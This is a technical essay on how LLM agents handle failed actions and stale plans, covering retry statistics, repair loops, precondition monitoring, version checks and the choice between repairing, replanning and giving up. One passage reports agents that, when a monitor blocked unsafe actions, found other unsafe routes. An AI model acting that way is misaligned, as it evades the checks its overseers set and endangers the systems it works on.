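Suppose that 60 per cent of an agent's failed actions are transient faults, and that each retry of one succeeds half the time. The other 40 per cent come from violated assumptions, which no retry can fix. If the harness allows three retries, it clears the fault in

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.5^3) = 0.525$$

or 52.5 per cent of cases. If all three fail, the probability that an assumption is false is

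$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5^3} \approx 0.84.$$

The table extends the calculation to other limits.

| Retries | Failures cleared so far | Chance of a violated assumption if none has worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 57% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 73% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 84% |
| 5 | 58.1% | 96% |
| 8 | 59.8% | 99% |

A run of failures is some evidence that the plan is stale, but it accumulates slowly because each failed retry only doubles the odds. The text of an error can be much stronger evidence. If a message is 100 times more likely when an assumption is false than when a fault is transient, a single failure with that message raises the probability of a false assumption from 40 to 98.5 per cent. An unknown column error is probably that kind of message, but a harness that only counts failures treats it the same as a timeout.

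The meaning of the count also depends on the mix of faults. If violated assumptions caused only 10 per cent of failures, the probability of a violated assumption after three failed retries would be 47 per cent, so a single limit for every tool makes little sense. The calculation also assumes that retries are independent. Three retries within a minute will all fail during an hour-long outage, so the second and third add little evidence. Even when the probability is high, the count can't be used to identify which assumption has failed.

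*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) includes a small test comparing blind retries with verification on errors that the researchers had not planted. Retries succeeded in none of the 16 cases and verification in all 16. With so few cases, the true success rate for retries could be as high as about 20 per cent. The verifier also had the evaluator's answer key, which an agent in real use would not have.

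### Retries with the failure still in view

Retries may also get worse as they go. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent that must complete $T$ steps in a row and starts again if any of them fails. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$. Later attempts take place with the failure still in the transcript, and each step then fails with a higher probability, $\varepsilon_1$. The chances of completing a whole attempt are

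$$p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T \quad \text{and} \quad p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T,$$

and the chance of success within $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

Yang calls $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_0$ the cascade ratio and estimates it from results that Verdent, a maker of coding agents, published for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Verdent's agent fixed 76.1 per cent of the bugs on one attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. Independent attempts would have reached 98.6 per cent, which is 17.4 percentage points higher. To match the observed 81.2 per cent, $p_1$ must be 0.113. Yang assumes eight steps per attempt, so the failure rate per step is 3.4 per cent at first and 23.9 per cent after a failure, a cascade ratio of 7.1.

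The results show a gap of 17.4 points, but their support for the cascade ratio is much weaker. Yang reports that the model fits with an error below 0.001, but a close fit was guaranteed because Yang chose one free parameter to match one observation. The same data also give a ratio of 3.7 if the task is assumed to have a single step and almost 8 if it is assumed to be very long. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* defines its second figure as the share of bugs resolved within three attempts, which could equally describe attempts that each began with a clean transcript.

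A simpler model, without contamination, fits just as well. Suppose that the agent cannot fix about 19 per cent of the bugs and has a 94 per cent chance of fixing each of the others on any attempt, however often it has failed before. One attempt then fixes 76.1 per cent of the bugs and three fix 81.2 per cent. The calculation is the same as the one for retries, with hard bugs in place of violated assumptions.

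Yang's comparisons favour this reading. Two other coding agents made five attempts, each started afresh so that earlier failures could not affect later attempts. One agent's success rate rose from 33.2 per cent on a single attempt to 49.5 per cent within five, and the other's rose from 26.8 to 44.1 per cent. The rates expected under independence were 86.7 and 79.0 per cent. Yang attributes these gaps to some tasks being harder than others and treats that as a separate problem. But if differences in difficulty can produce gaps of 35 to 37 points, they could also account for Verdent's gap of 17.4 points.

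*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows the same pattern. Ten models each made eight independent attempts at chains of 20 coding requests. Depending on the model, an average attempt completed 39 to 67 per cent of the chains, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 60 to 84 per cent. If failures had been unrelated across attempts, even a model with a 39 per cent success rate would have completed 98 per cent of the chains at least once in eight attempts. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 5.4 per cent expected by chance. The failures evidently came from particular requests, so extra attempts helped less than the average success rate would suggest.

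Yang recommends clearing the transcript before each retry and calculates that this would have let Verdent's agent resolve 21 per cent more bugs within the same three attempts. Yang's calculation assumes that a recorded failure can only do harm, but Gumaan's small model did worst when the harness deleted its failed calls, because it repeated them. In the migration, a worker that restarted from step 2 would list the columns again and could find `contact_phone`, but one that restarted from step 8 with a clean transcript and the old instruction would write to `phone`.

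### When another repair does harm

Many systems use a repair loop instead of plain retries. A verifier checks a proposed solution, a repairer revises it if it fails the check, and the loop repeats up to a fixed limit. The limit has to protect against damage as well as waste, because a repairer can break a correct solution.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a rule for when to stop. Let $b$ be the probability that the current solution is valid, $\alpha$ the chance that a repair fixes an invalid solution, and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a valid one. The expected gain from one more repair is

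$$G = (1-b)\alpha - b\beta,$$

which is positive only while

$$b < b^* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If repairs fix 40 per cent of invalid solutions and break 10 per cent of valid ones, $b^*$ is 0.8. Another repair then raises the chance of a valid result by 10 percentage points at $b = 0.6$ and lowers it by 5 at $b = 0.9$. In the settings that Wu and colleagues measured, $b^*$ ranged from 0.289 to 0.954. The same confidence could therefore justify another repair in one setting and stopping in another, so no single limit on rounds would suit them all.

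A system can't observe $b$ directly, so the method, VRR-Stop, queries the verifier eight times per round and updates $b$ from the votes, allowing for how often the verifier accepts invalid solutions and rejects valid ones. It estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from up to 300 examples of solutions before and after repair, which must be labeled valid or invalid. If the verifier can barely distinguish good solutions from bad, Wu and colleagues advise switching to VRR-Guard, a fallback that keeps the existing solution unless a new one wins at least five more of the eight votes.

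The tests of these rules mainly used school mathematics problems, with some harder mathematics, programming and tool use. The stress settings used deliberately mismatched prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on the school problems.

| Setting | No repair | Five repairs every time | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
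| Qwen 3B, stress | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 7B, stress | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, stress | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

Under stress, a fixed five rounds of repair turned most of the correct answers into wrong ones. The stopping rule scored 72.2 per cent, compared with 11.6 for the fixed five rounds and 70.0 for no repairs at all. The comparison with five rounds overstates what the rule adds, because its 2.2-point lead over making no repairs could be chance. When repair worked well, the fixed five rounds did best. The rule is useful because it avoids the worst policy without requiring advance knowledge of whether repair will work well. It failed badly with Llama, whose verifier accepted valid and invalid answers at almost the same rate.

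Even with a better verifier, which distinguished valid from invalid answers well, five forced repairs cut accuracy on the school problems from 72.7 to 9.7 per cent, so unlimited repair was still unsafe. The models were small and the conditions artificial, so current agents may not show a drop of the same size.

If the repairer of a stale plan doesn't know that the column has a new name and can't find out, $\alpha$ is close to zero, and so is $b^*$. The rule correctly stops further repairs, which would be pointless. But VRR-Stop can only repair the current solution or commit to it, so it would commit to the plan despite good evidence that the plan is invalid. An agent in the worker's position needs a way to stop without carrying out the plan.

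### What one round of replanning adds

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) measured what happens when an agent gets one chance to replan. Their agents worked on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. A model wrote a list of subgoals and tried to carry out each one, while a checker judged whether it had succeeded. If a subgoal still failed after several tries, the model decided whether the plan could be saved. If so, it continued from the last successful subgoal, and if not, it wrote a new plan.

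With GPT-5 nano, the model Aghzal and colleagues studied most closely, one round of replanning substantially raised the shares of subgoals and tasks completed. But exact matches with the steps in human-written plans fell from 60.6 to 56.1 per cent for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7 to 59.0 per cent for plans in PDDL, a formal planning language. The researchers conclude that a plan made after exploring a website is easier to carry out, even if it matches human-written plans less closely. By then the agent had seen which pages and buttons existed, so it had better information for the new plan.

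Some of the gain may come from the extra actions that a second plan allows. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved very little, which Aghzal and colleagues attribute to its weakness in carrying out plans, a problem that a new plan can't fix. Even with human-written plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4 per cent of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 10.4 per cent of its failures came from repeating the same action more than three times. All three models tested were small, and GPT-5 nano was the judge throughout.

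Aghzal and colleagues suggest giving agents an explicit way to signal that the website doesn't match their expectations, instead of forcing them to choose another click at every step. An agent could then ask for a new plan after one informative error, without first using up its retries.

### Bounded cost and the old assumption

A hard limit guarantees that the attempts will end if it covers every loop. Limits on nested loops multiply. Suppose the harness in the migration retries each rejected command three times, for four attempts in total, and the coordinator uses Microsoft's sample settings with one command per round. If the ten-round limit applies to the whole run, the database will reject at most 40 writes. If the count restarts with every plan, the stall and reset limits end the work after 12 rounds and 48 rejected writes. The developer can calculate the worst case in advance under either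 setup, but not for an agent that decides for itself when to give up.

A cap on retries or replans guarantees a limit only on what the system counts. Forty rejected writes do little harm to a database, but a few failed logins can lock an account, so capping the number of attempts doesn't necessarily limit the harm. A cap on rounds also doesn't limit how long the customer records stay frozen unless each round has its own time limit.

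A limit doesn't guarantee that the replans will be better. After the first four stalled rounds, the coordinator might send the telephone numbers in smaller batches, and after the next four it might reconnect before each write. Both plans would still write to `phone`. The web agents improved because they learned something about the websites before they replanned. For the coordinator to improve in the same way, someone has to look at the table again or pass on the error message before the coordinator writes its next plan.

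## Checking a plan's assumptions directly

A system can record the facts each step depends on and check them before running the step, without waiting for an error. Robot planners worked this way more than fifty years ago, and their methods suit the migration well because the system can query the database for its current columns.

### Preconditions and triangle tables

A precondition is a fact that must hold before an action can work. STRIPS, a Stanford Research Institute planning program for a mobile robot, stored each action's preconditions and the facts the action makes true or false. A companion program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried out the plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the first version of PLANEX. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains how PLANEX could tell which part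 of a plan still applied.

They stored each plan in a triangle table. Every step has a row listing the facts it needs, and the columns show whether each fact was true at the start or came from an earlier step. A final row does the same for the goal. From this table PLANEX could work out the kernel for any step $i$, which is everything that must already be true for the plan to succeed from that step onwards. If $P_j$ is the set of facts that step $j$ needs, and $P_{n+1}$ is the set that the goal needs, the kernel is

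$$K_i = \bigcup_{j=i}^{n+1} \{\,p \in P_j : \text{no step from } i \text{ to } j-1 \text{ supplies } p\,\}.$$

Suppose the robot must go into the next room and push a box back through the door. The second step needs both the robot and the box to be in the next room. Of these two conditions, only the box's location is in the first kernel, because the first step takes the robot there but no step puts the box there.

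After each action, PLANEX checked the kernels backwards from the goal until it found one that was true, then carried out the corresponding step. It could therefore skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. If no kernel was true, STRIPS made a new plan, often just a short sequence of actions that led back to the old plan.

In the migration, the kernel for step 5 includes the column `phone`, because step 8 needs it and steps 5 to 7 don't create it. A harness that tested the whole kernel would detect the rename before step 5, but one that tested only step 5's own preconditions wouldn't detect it until just before step 8.

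PLANEX compared kernels with its stored model of the world, so it depended on that model being current. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, which describes another planner, assumes that new information arrives as logical statements and does not cover how to derive them from sensors. Software agents can get this information more easily, but something still has to query the database, or the worker will keep using the column list from step 2.

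### The reasons behind a plan

The choice of a plan can also depend on facts that none of its steps require. In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) had the planner Prodigy record the facts that influenced its choices, including facts about options it had rejected, and monitor them for changes while it was still planning. If it had planned to land a helicopter in one city because another had bad weather, it would monitor the weather in both.

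A change could lead Prodigy to add steps, cut steps it no longer needed, or switch to an alternative. Prodigy also monitored sets of objects. If a plan required loading every package in Pittsburgh and a new package arrived, Prodigy added loading that package to its goals.

Veloso and colleagues gave Prodigy artificial problems with solutions of up to 30 steps and made a shortcut available during planning. Prodigy finished planning sooner with monitors, but saved less time when the shortcut appeared later. In another experiment, they made a condition false that Prodigy had no way to restore. It produced a faulty plan without monitors but switched to a working one with them. Veloso and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and had not yet settled how a planner should decide whether a change justifies revising the plan.

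The coordinator in the earlier example ordered the migration to save on hosting fees. The fees are not a precondition of any copying step, so a triangle table for the worker's plan would leave them out. But they are a reason for the coordinator's choice, so the coordinator should watch them even though the worker doesn't need to.

### An assumption register for the migration

In STRIPS, people wrote the preconditions for every action. An LLM's plan is usually ordinary text, so someone has to add the preconditions. One way is to keep an assumption register, which lists each assumption the plan makes and how to test it. The table shows part of a register for the migration.

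| Assumption | How it was known | Test | How long the answer stays good | Steps that rest on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer table has a column called `phone` | The worker saw it at step 2 | List the columns again | Until someone changes the table's layout | 8 |
| `phone` may hold every customer's number | The coordinator inferred it from the name | Ask the team that owns the table | Until that team changes the column or its rules | 8, 11 |
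| The worker's login can write to the table | The coordinator requested this permission | Write a test record and remove it | Until the login expires or its permissions change | 4–9 |
| Customer records are not changing | The worker paused changes at step 3 | Look for changes made since the pause | A few minutes | 4–11 |
| The backup can restore the old database | The backup program reported success | Restore it to a spare machine | Until someone alters or deletes the backup | 12 |

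The second column separates observations from guesses. The second assumption is a guess, and listing the columns again would not test it. The fourth column is harder to fill in, because "until someone changes the layout" is useful only if the harness is notified of such changes. Otherwise, the harness has to retest the assumption after a set interval.

Suppose the harness tests the first assumption before every step up to step 8. Before step 5, it lists the columns and finds no `phone`, which the register records as required for step 8. None of the stagnation detectors could have raised an alarm this early. The check would work equally well on a database that creates missing fields.

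The time saved depends on what the coordinator decides. If each copying step takes an hour, the coordinator hears about the rename three hours earlier. Steps 5 to 7 don't use the column, so the worker could continue with them while it waits for an answer. The migration may then lose no time if the coordinator approves `contact_phone`. If the coordinator cancels the migration instead, the company avoids up to three hours of useless copying with its customer records frozen.

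The harness should run the tests and compare the results itself where it can. An agent with a tool for listing columns may never call it. Even if it does, Engländer and colleagues' experiments with planted solutions suggest that it could overlook a column's new name in the output.

### Refusing a plan made against an older version

A version check records which version of something the planner used and rejects the plan if that version is no longer current, without testing each assumption separately. Ordinary software has used version checks for years, and *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* proposes them for the stored plans of LLM agents.

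Terraform, a program that sets up and changes cloud infrastructure, can save a plan and apply it later. The saved file contains the final results of the planning decisions, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, so Terraform does not reconsider them when it applies the plan. The forum user kansberry, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, asked how Terraform decides that such a plan is out of date. A reply explained that Terraform keeps a record of the infrastructure, called the state, and gives each series of state snapshots a fixed identifier, the lineage, and each new snapshot a higher serial number. The plan file includes both values. If $s$ is the serial number and $\ell$ the lineage, Terraform applies the plan only if

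$$s_{\text{plan}} = s_{\text{latest}} \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_{\text{plan}} = \ell_{\text{latest}}.$$

If only the serial numbers differ, Terraform reports that the saved plan is stale. HashiCorp's hosted service automatically discards a saved plan if the state changes before someone confirms the plan.

The comparison takes little compute and doesn't require understanding the plan, but it raises false alarms. As a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* points out, a command that changes only Terraform's records can make a plan stale even if nothing meaningful has changed. The comparison can also miss a real change. If someone alters a server by hand and Terraform hasn't yet updated its state, the serial number stays the same and the old plan passes. Terraform has a separate feature that lists outside changes, and IBM notes that newer versions include a change only if it relates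 to something the plan would modify.

HTTP, the protocol programs use to communicate with web servers, lets a program attach the check to the action itself. A server can label each version of a record with a tag. To change the record, a program sends the tag back in an `If-Match` header, and the server refuses the change if the tag is out of date. Fielding, who edited an earlier version of the standard, says the purpose is to prevent lost updates, in which one program accidentally overwrites another's work.

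The server signals a refusal with error 412, "Precondition Failed". http.dev's *If-Match* advises fetching the record again, reapplying the change to the current version and sending it with the new tag, because the original request will fail every time. *412 Precondition Failed* explains that a program can save a request by asking the server to include the current version in its refusal. This would put the current version in an agent's transcript alongside the error.

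The header offers protection only if the server supports it. The current standard requires a server to test the tag before carrying out the request, but Thomson (2025) agreed in a mailing-list discussion that this applies only if the server handles the header, which is optional. A developer therefore has to confirm that an out-of-date tag blocks the change.

For the migration, the harness could fingerprint the table's layout at step 2 and compare that with a new fingerprint before each step. This would catch the rename before step 5, as well as changes that nobody had put in the register, such as a new limit on the length of a phone number. But it would raise an alarm if the other team added a column that the migration never uses, and it would miss a change in what `phone` means.

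An agent may also respond badly to a refusal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a test in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of agents' unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Similarly, if the harness stops a worker from writing to `phone`, the worker might put the numbers in whatever column accepts them.

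### Scoring how much has changed

In an environment that changes constantly, a strict version check would reject every plan. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao et al., 2025) studies this problem with agents that rescue objects from simulated fires, floods and wind. The simulation keeps running at 30 frames per second while a model thinks, so a plan can go stale before the agent takes its first step.

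Their planner uses an LLM to list the objects in the order in which the agent should fetch them. The agent follows the list without consulting the model again until a staleness score reaches 0.6. The score compares the present frame $t$ with the frame $\tau$ in which the model made the plan:

$$\text{staleness} = \sum_{k \in \{T, A, O, H\}} \lambda_k S_k.$$

Here $S_T$ measures the time that has passed, $S_A$ the agent's movement, $S_O$ changes in the objects, and $S_H$ changes in the hazard. The $\lambda$ values are weights. For the objects, the score is

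$$S_O = \frac{\sum_o w(o)\,\mathbb{I}[z_t(o) \neq z_\tau(o)]}{\sum_o w(o)}, \qquad w(o) = 1 + \beta \max(v_t(o), v_\tau(o)),$$

where $z(o)$ records whether an object is visible, where it is and whether the agent has rescued it, $v(o)$ is its value, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the record has changed and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose a room contains two objects worth 5 points and three worth 1 point, and $\beta$ is 1. The weights are then 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2. If one valuable object moves, $S_O$ is 6/18, or 0.33. If a cheap one moves, it is 0.11. The hazard term averages the change in the hazard over the parts of the map that both snapshots cover.

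The table shows the average delay before each action and the share of the objects' total value that the agents saved. A damaged object counts for half its value. The checker is a second LLM that runs in the background and tests whether the current action still makes sense.

| Agent | Delay (seconds) | Value saved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 | 0.21 |
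| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.83 | 0.11 |
| Simple rules with checker | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Planner with staleness score | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Planner with staleness score and checker | 0.38 | 0.44 |

GPT-3.5 was the best of the ordinary LLM agents because it was quick. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than it when the simulation was paused while the models thought.

Zheng and colleagues didn't test the planner without the staleness score, so the gain may come mostly from calling the model less often. They didn't give the weights. Fine-tuning may explain part of the full agent's lead, since its checker was a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on 1,000 expert examples raised GPT-3.5's own result from 0.25 to 0.35. The checker nearly doubled the result of the simple rules, but it also directed the agent towards more valuable objects, so the improvement doesn't show how often it caught a stale action.

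A threshold can still help. In one fire, GPT-5 kept changing its target and lost time it needed for the rescue. A planner that ignores small changes avoids this, but it may miss a small change that matters.

That risk is serious for the migration. If the new table has 40 columns of equal weight, renaming one removes an item and adds another, so 2 of the 41 distinct items across the two lists have changed and $S_O$ is about 0.05. The score would stay well below 0.6 even though the plan can no longer succeed. Such a score suits plans that get gradually worse as the world changes. The harness needs to test separately any single fact that can make a plan fail.

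### When a check is worth its cost

Listing columns takes a moment, but restoring a backup to a spare machine might take hours. Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, works out when a check is worth making. Let $p$ be the probability that the assumption has failed, $v_{\text{early}}$ the value of the best plan available if the agent learns this now, $v_{\text{late}}$ the value of what it can still do if it finds out by attempting the step, and $c$ the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if

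$$p\,(v_{\text{early}} - v_{\text{late}}) > c.$$

If there is a 1 in 50 chance that the column has changed, and learning this before step 5 would save three hours, the check saves 3.6 minutes on average and is worth doing if it takes less time than that. Listing the columns takes far less. Asking the other team what the column is for might take someone 20 minutes, which is too long if only time is at stake. But if the worker might otherwise give a sales team the phone numbers of customers who refused calls, the harm is much greater and the question is worth asking.

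An earlier check is not always better. Boutilier's example is a traffic jam on a road that the driver won't reach for several hours, by which time the jam may have cleared. In the migration, the company's website might be down for maintenance during step 4 and working again well before step 11, in which case changing the plan at step 4 would be a mistake. The value of checking now also depends on whether the agent will check again later.

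Checks can also be wrong. If the column has changed in 1 case in 50, and the check detects every change but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other cases, about a third of its alarms are false. Repeating a quick check before stopping the work makes sense, as long as the second result doesn't come from the same outdated source.

Boutilier can calculate the exact best schedule of checks only for tiny plans. Even three steps with three preconditions were hard for the algorithms of the time. His approximation schedules checks for each precondition separately and then combines the schedules, and it performed well on a small set of problems. A developer of an LLM agent would rarely know the probabilities this method needs, but can still apply the rule roughly by running quick tests before every step and saving slow ones for steps that are hard to undo. A slow test such as restoring the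 backup belongs just before step 12, when the worker is about to retire the old database.

### The gap between the check and the action

An assumption can fail after the harness has checked it. Suppose the other team changes the table's layout once a week on average, at random times. If the harness lists the columns one second before a write that takes an instant, the chance of a change in between is less than two in a million. If copying the telephone numbers takes an hour, the chance of a change before it finishes is about 0.6 per cent. Most of that risk comes from changes made during the copying, which a check beforehand can't detect.

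The model's thinking time adds to the gap between the check and the action. If the worker lists the columns and then spends ten seconds composing a command, the list is ten seconds old before the command runs. The harness can avoid this delay by running the check after the model has written the command, just before sending it.

An even safer option is to have the system that carries out the action test the condition itself, as a web server does with `If-Match`. The database at step 8 already does this for the column's name. For a long copying job, the worker could divide the records into batches and check before each one, or lock the table's layout until the job is finished, if the database allows it. A lock rules out any layout change while the job runs, but it also stops the other team from making changes, so the coordinator may need to get their agreement first.

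### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The main objection to checking assumptions directly is that the ones that fail are often ones nobody thought to record. Suppose the register contains half of the assumptions that will fail, and its tests detect 90 per cent of those failures in time. The system then catches 45 per cent of all failures, however often it runs the tests. Passing every check may also make people less careful about the other 55 per cent.

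The problem goes back to the first robot planners. In the experiments of Fikes and colleagues, the preconditions for pushing a box through a door included that the door was open and that the robot was next to the box, but not that the box was narrow enough to fit. Omitting the width condition was sensible in a laboratory with boxes about two feet high, and listing every such condition would have made planning unmanageable. But a box too wide for the door would have satisfied every kernel and still got stuck.

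The objection limits what a register can do, but a register is still useful because many failures involve ordinary things like names, permissions and versions. Broad checks can catch some of the other failures. A fingerprint of the whole layout covers columns that nobody listed, as long as someone thought to include the table. Checking results catches still more. If the worker reads back a sample of telephone numbers after step 8, using the program that will need them, it can discover that they are missing even if nobody predicted the cause. This happens later than a precondition test would catch the problem, but before step 11 sends customers to the new database.

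Past runs are another source of assumptions. The harness can record every file, column and login that a successful run used and propose each one as an entry. A model can read the same transcripts and suggest less obvious entries, as AGNI's analyser does when it looks for something to break. Each failure can also add an entry, so that the next migration checks for the same mistake. However, a transcript shows mainly what the agent touched. If every earlier migration wrote to `phone` without trouble, the transcripts might not mention the rule about customers who refuse calls.

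LLMs also make mistakes when they translate requirements into a form a program can test. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of LLM translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning. They warn that the evidence behind most of their review's main claims is very uncertain. The figure also measures accuracy rather than coverage, and a model could translate every assumption it lists perfectly but omit the one that fails.

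Researchers could measure coverage by having a model write a register of assumptions for each task in a set, running the tasks in environments that change independently of the registers, and counting how many of the resulting failures involved an assumption in the register. AGNI's tests can't measure coverage because AGNI breaks only assumptions that its analyser has already found.

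## Choosing between repairing, replanning and giving up

When a check or an error shows that an assumption is false, the agent can repair the plan, make a new one, or give up and perhaps hand the task to a coordinator. With the retry and reset counters described earlier, the agent chooses based on the number of retries or resets, regardless of how much damage there is. It would choose better by considering how much of the plan the false assumption affects, how much work a new plan would take, and who else relies on the old one.

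### Plans as commitments

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Bratman (1992) argues that an agent should leave its plans alone by default. He gives two reasons for deciding things in advance. There may be little time to deliberate when the moment to act arrives, and settled plans let people coordinate with others and with their own later activities. A plan that its owner keeps reopening is of little use for either purpose.

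That default no longer holds when an agent learns that an action is impossible. The agent must then reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend to do something they believe they can't do. Other news only gives the agent a reason to think about reconsidering. In one of Bratman's examples, someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. They might prefer the concert if they thought it through again, but doing so takes effort and may upset other arrangements, and the gain may be too small to justify that. Bratman argues that it can be reasonable to stick with the theatre in such a case. People seldom weigh this up each time, and rely instead on habits that work well enough in the long run.

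The migration involves both kinds of news. The worker learns from the error at step 8 that it can't write to `phone`, so it has to reconsider. The old provider's price cut doesn't block any step, so the coordinator has to judge whether reopening the decision is worth the effort.

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and the agent scores points by reaching them in time. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly because they spent less time deliberating, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly because a bold agent could keep heading for a hole that had disappeared.

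An agent that reconsiders its plan only after a relevant change can avoid both kinds of waste, if it can tell which changes are relevant. The tests in an assumption register are meant to identify those changes, but they don't determine what the agent should do once it decides to reconsider.

### How much of the old plan survives

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared replanning from scratch with a method that adapts the existing plan. They measured how far a new plan $\pi'$ departs from the old plan $\pi$ by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

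$$D(\pi, \pi') = |\pi \setminus \pi'| + |\pi' \setminus \pi|.$$

If the worker writes to `contact_phone` instead of `phone`, the distance is 2, because one action disappears and another takes its place.

Repair kept plans closer to the original than replanning did, and could also produce them faster. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) cites one set of tests in which repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0 per cent. Later methods, examined in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), break a job into a hierarchy of tasks and use it to find the part of the plan that failed. Repair isn't always faster, though. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved that, in the worst case, adapting an old plan takes at least as much computation as making a new one.

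Fox and colleagues argued that stability is valuable because people and other agents work more easily with an agent whose plans are predictable. But a small distance between the old and new plans doesn't guarantee that the change is harmless. The measure ignores order, so a new migration plan with the same steps would have a distance of zero from the original even if it retired the old database before moving the website off it.

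*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) distinguishes replanning that starts afresh, replanning that stays close to the old plan, and replanning that respects commitments to other agents. In the simulations in *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023), plans at the same distance from the original could disrupt other agents to different degrees. The paper therefore measures how many of the original plan's resources, such as bookings, a repair keeps. In the migration, the worker could write the telephone numbers to `contact_phone` or to a temporary table of its own. Both changes have a distance of 2, but only the first puts data into a column that another team uses.

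### Three payoffs and a threshold

Tewari's model combines these considerations in one calculation. Let $V$ be the value of the best plan still available after the change, and let $n$ be the number of steps remaining. The effective depth $d$ is the share of those steps that the damage reaches. The payoffs are

$$U_R = V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma\,\delta_R(d)\,n \quad \text{for repair,}$$

$$U_P = V - c_P - \sigma\,\delta_P\,n \quad \text{for replanning, and}$$

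$$U_A = W \quad \text{for abandoning the plan.}$$

Here $c_R$ and $c_P$ are the costs of producing the repaired plan and the new one, and $\Delta$ is the quality lost by patching the old plan instead of using the best new one. $\delta_R$ and $\delta_P$ measure how much repairing and replanning change the plan per remaining step. $W$ is the value of the best alternative, such as handing the task to a person.

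The stability weight $\sigma$ measures how much each unit of change to the plan burdens others. For example, someone may have approved the old plan, or another agent may have arranged its work around it. If nobody relies on the plan, $\sigma$ is zero.

The agent should recheck the broken steps and every later step that depends on them, directly or through other steps. Some of the later steps may turn out to be sound.

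Tewari assumes that the cost of repair, the loss of quality and the amount of change all start at zero and rise with the depth of the damage. Repair is then better than replanning only when the damage is shallower than some threshold $d^*$. A higher stability price raises this threshold, because repair changes less of the plan, and a high enough price makes repair better at every depth. If a new plan is worth less than $W$, replanning is no longer worthwhile, and the agent should repair the plan only when doing so is worth at least $W$.

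### The migration before step 5

Suppose the harness lists the columns before step 5 and finds that `phone` is gone. Eight steps remain, and the fourth of them, step 8, is broken. If each step depends on the one before, the worker must recheck steps 8 to 12, which are five of the eight remaining steps, so $d = 5/8 = 0.625$.

The remaining figures are invented for illustration. Let the best available plan be worth 100 and replanning cost 10. Let repair cost $20d$ and lose another $20d$ in quality, which comes to 12.5 each. Repair changes $0.4d$ per remaining step, or 2 units in total, while replanning changes 0.8 per step, or 6.4 units. The payoffs are then

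$$U_R = 75 - 2\sigma \quad \text{and} \quad U_P = 90 - 6.4\sigma.$$

| Stability price | Repair | Replan | Better of the two | Best choice if a handover is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 90 | Replan | Replan |
| 2 | 71 | 77.2 | Replan | Hand over |
| 5 | 65 | 58 | Repair | Hand over |

Replanning is better when nobody else relies on the plan, but it loses its lead as the price rises. The two are equal at

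$$\sigma^* = \frac{\Delta(d) + c_R(d) - c_P}{n\,[\delta_P - \delta_R(d)]} = \frac{12.5 + 12.5 - 10}{8 \times 0.55} \approx 3.41.$$

Repair is never worth more than 75, so a handover worth 80 is better than repair at every price. It is also better than replanning once the price exceeds about 1.56. If a handover were worth only 60, the best response would be replanning up to a price of 3.41, repair from there to 7.5, and a handover above that.

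The less effort it takes to make a new plan, the more often replanning is the better choice. If replanning took no effort in this example, the price above which repair is better would rise from 3.41 to 5.68. If, in addition, nobody relied on the plan, the agent in the model would replan after every disturbance, however small. Tewari concludes that as LLMs make planning easier, other people's reliance on a plan will become the only reason to keep it.

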